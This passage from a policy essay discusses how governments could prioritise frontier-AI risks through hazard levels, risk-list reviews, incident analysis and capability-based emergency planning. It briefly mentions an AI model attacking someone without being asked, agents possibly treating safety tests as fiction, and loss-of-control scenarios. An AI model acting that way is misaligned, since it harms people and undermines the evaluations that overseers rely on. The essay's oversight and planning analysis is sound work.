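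SAFE AI would do the most to address the risks that current testing neglects, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It would also have CAISI, an office with a few dozen staff at most, judge how fast the world's largest AI companies may move. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

The *Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, proposed in November 2026, would use public hazard levels modelled on nuclear and laboratory safety. Laboratories use four biosafety levels to decide which precautions they need before they handle a microbe, while the international nuclear scale rates an accident from 1 to 7 after it happens. A capability threshold resembles the biosafety levels, because it should determine precautions in advance. A scale like the nuclear one would be more useful for AI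 incidents, because officials and the public still lack a common way to describe their severity.

Biosafety levels also take account of defences, such as whether a vaccine exists. An AI model's hazard level could similarly fall once software companies fix the flaws it can exploit. The comparison has limits, because a stored virus changes little from year to year, whereas a model's level could rise whenever someone connects it to better tools.

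### Adding and dropping risks

An office should need less evidence to add a risk than to drop one. A believable path to severe harm, along with a test showing that models are getting past the main obstacle, should be enough to add a risk. Waiting for an attack would be far too late if that attack could cause a pandemic. Good reasons to drop a risk include a defence that works even against attackers with AI help, another agency taking over the work, or repeated tests with strong elicitation that find little uplift. If models saturate a test, the office should use a harder one rather than drop the risk.

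This rule would make the list grow until no risk got enough attention, so each entry should expire after a fixed period unless the office makes a fresh case for keeping it. The office should publish its reasons either way. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list in 2025, it explained why, so critics could identify the weak point in its argument. Executive Order 14409 gives no reason for leaving out biological weapons.

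The right interval between reviews depends on how fast an ability is changing. If hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, it would grow nearly sixfold between yearly reviews and about 2.4-fold between six-monthly ones. Six months seems reasonable for hacking, and longer for slower-moving risks. The office should also agree in advance on events that would force an early review, such as a serious incident or the release of a dangerous open-weight model.

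Scheduled reviews can only use evidence that somebody has collected, so the office should reserve some time for open-ended exploration, which had little downside in the earlier toy model. That time is hard to protect when a deadline approaches, so managers should need written permission to reassign it. If a second team can reproduce a worrying discovery, the office could add the risk to the list until the next review.

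After each serious incident, the office can use the incident report to check whether the harm was on its list and whether the model's test scores had given any warning. The list needs to change if the harm was missing, while the test or the threshold is at fault if the harm was listed but the scores looked safe. The Hugging Face break-in involved both problems. Hacking was already a priority, and OpenAI was testing for it at the time, but governments had paid much less attention in their lists to whether a model would attack someone without being asked to.

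Incidents are a biased sample, however. They reveal common, visible failures much sooner than rare catastrophes, so a year without a biological weapons incident is a poor reason to stop testing for that capability. Legal reporting duties also have gaps, so the office can't count on hearing about every incident.

An office can partly make up for this by listing what it can't yet test, as UK AISI did in October 2026 when it published a statement of gaps in its evaluations. Such statements are useful because different gaps call for different responses. With more money, the institute can add active defenders to its cyber ranges. But nobody knows when researchers will be able to tell whether an agent treats an exercise as fiction, so a review should allow a wider safety margin for that gap.

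### Preparing without a ranking

Mengesha and colleagues doubt that governments can rank AI risks well enough to plan around the ranking. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, they note, but the resulting plans did not anticipate how people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Britain's national security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a yearly chance below 1 in 100,000, which could exclude many of the dangers that worry AI researchers.

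Their alternative, *capability-based planning*, starts from the capabilities that a government (not an AI model) must have in a crisis. Planners collect scenarios that differ as much as possible. For biology, they vary whether someone intends the harm, whether the user has legitimate access, and whether few or many people have the technology, which gives eight combinations. They then rate each possible government action, such as shutting down a model's computing power, on whether it would help in each scenario, whether officials could improvise it, and whether anything could replace it.

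A government can rank possible actions by applying different rules to the same ratings. It might favour actions that help in many scenarios without doing much damage, or guard only against the worst outcomes. In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. But when the planners counted only actions that could stop a crisis outright, containing a model's deployment ranked first. These results are tentative because the team rated only 13 of 65 actions, each at most twice.

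Some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 actions, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had an independent 90% chance of being ready for each action, it would have only a 28% chance of being ready for all 12. Governments could rely more on existing institutions in biological and cyber scenarios. The pilot also included concentration of power, which is missing from CAISI's published examples and from OpenAI's tracked risks.

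The method still requires judgement. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that the US government once used for emergency planning involved terrorism, which skewed its preparations. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that if planners give every scenario equal weight, the choice of scenarios determines the ranking.

Testing offices would still need to prioritise risks, because most tests cover only one. Emergency powers are more general. The authority to shut down a data centre, for example, could help after a cyberattack or a loss of control over an AI system. Governments can therefore rank risks for testing while preparing to respond to a much wider range. Capability-based planning does not specify when to spend money on a particular preparation, but a testing office's alert levels could.
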